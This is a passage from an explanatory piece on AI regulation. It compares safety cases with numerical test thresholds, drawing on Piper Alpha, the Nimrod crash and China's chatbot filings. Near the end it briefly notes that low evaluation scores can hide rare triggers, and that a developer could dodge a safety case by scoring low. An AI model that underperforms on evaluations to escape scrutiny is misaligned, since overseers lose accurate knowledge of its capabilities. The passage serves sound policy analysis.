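A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer writes it, and a regulator or outside expert looks for weaknesses. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Barnett and Thiergart's list would form the part of a safety case that connects test results to the claim of safety.

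A safety case can combine evidence that no single score captures, such as a model's abilities, its safeguards and the security of the company's computers. Unlike a score below a limit, it can also show why a system is safe, as METR's review of Anthropic's case did.

Because this approach is flexible, reviewers must judge whether an argument is good enough, and two competent reviewers may disagree. The developer also knows more than the reviewers and chooses what to include. A long document can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined the work.

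A numerical limit takes less work to check than a safety case and is more predictable. A small company can find out in an afternoon whether its chatbot meets China's refusal rates, and an official can apply the same limit to everyone. China's regulator also could not have reviewed a serious safety case for every service that filed. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services completed the national filing, according to MLex, or more than one a day. Bit Wise reports that the regulator was already struggling with the number of filings in 2024.

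Numerical thresholds work best when failures are frequent enough to count, the test resembles real use and no single failure is a disaster. Offensive answers, missed captions and rejected fingerprints fit this description. Safety cases are worth the effort for rare and very serious harms, where 3,000 trials without a failure would still leave too much risk, and for triggers, where a low score may only mean that nobody tried hard enough to find one.

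A regulator can use both by applying numerical limits for routine failures to every product and requiring a safety case only for the most capable models. It should choose those models by training compute or spending as well as by a capability score, so that a developer can't avoid the safety case just by scoring low.
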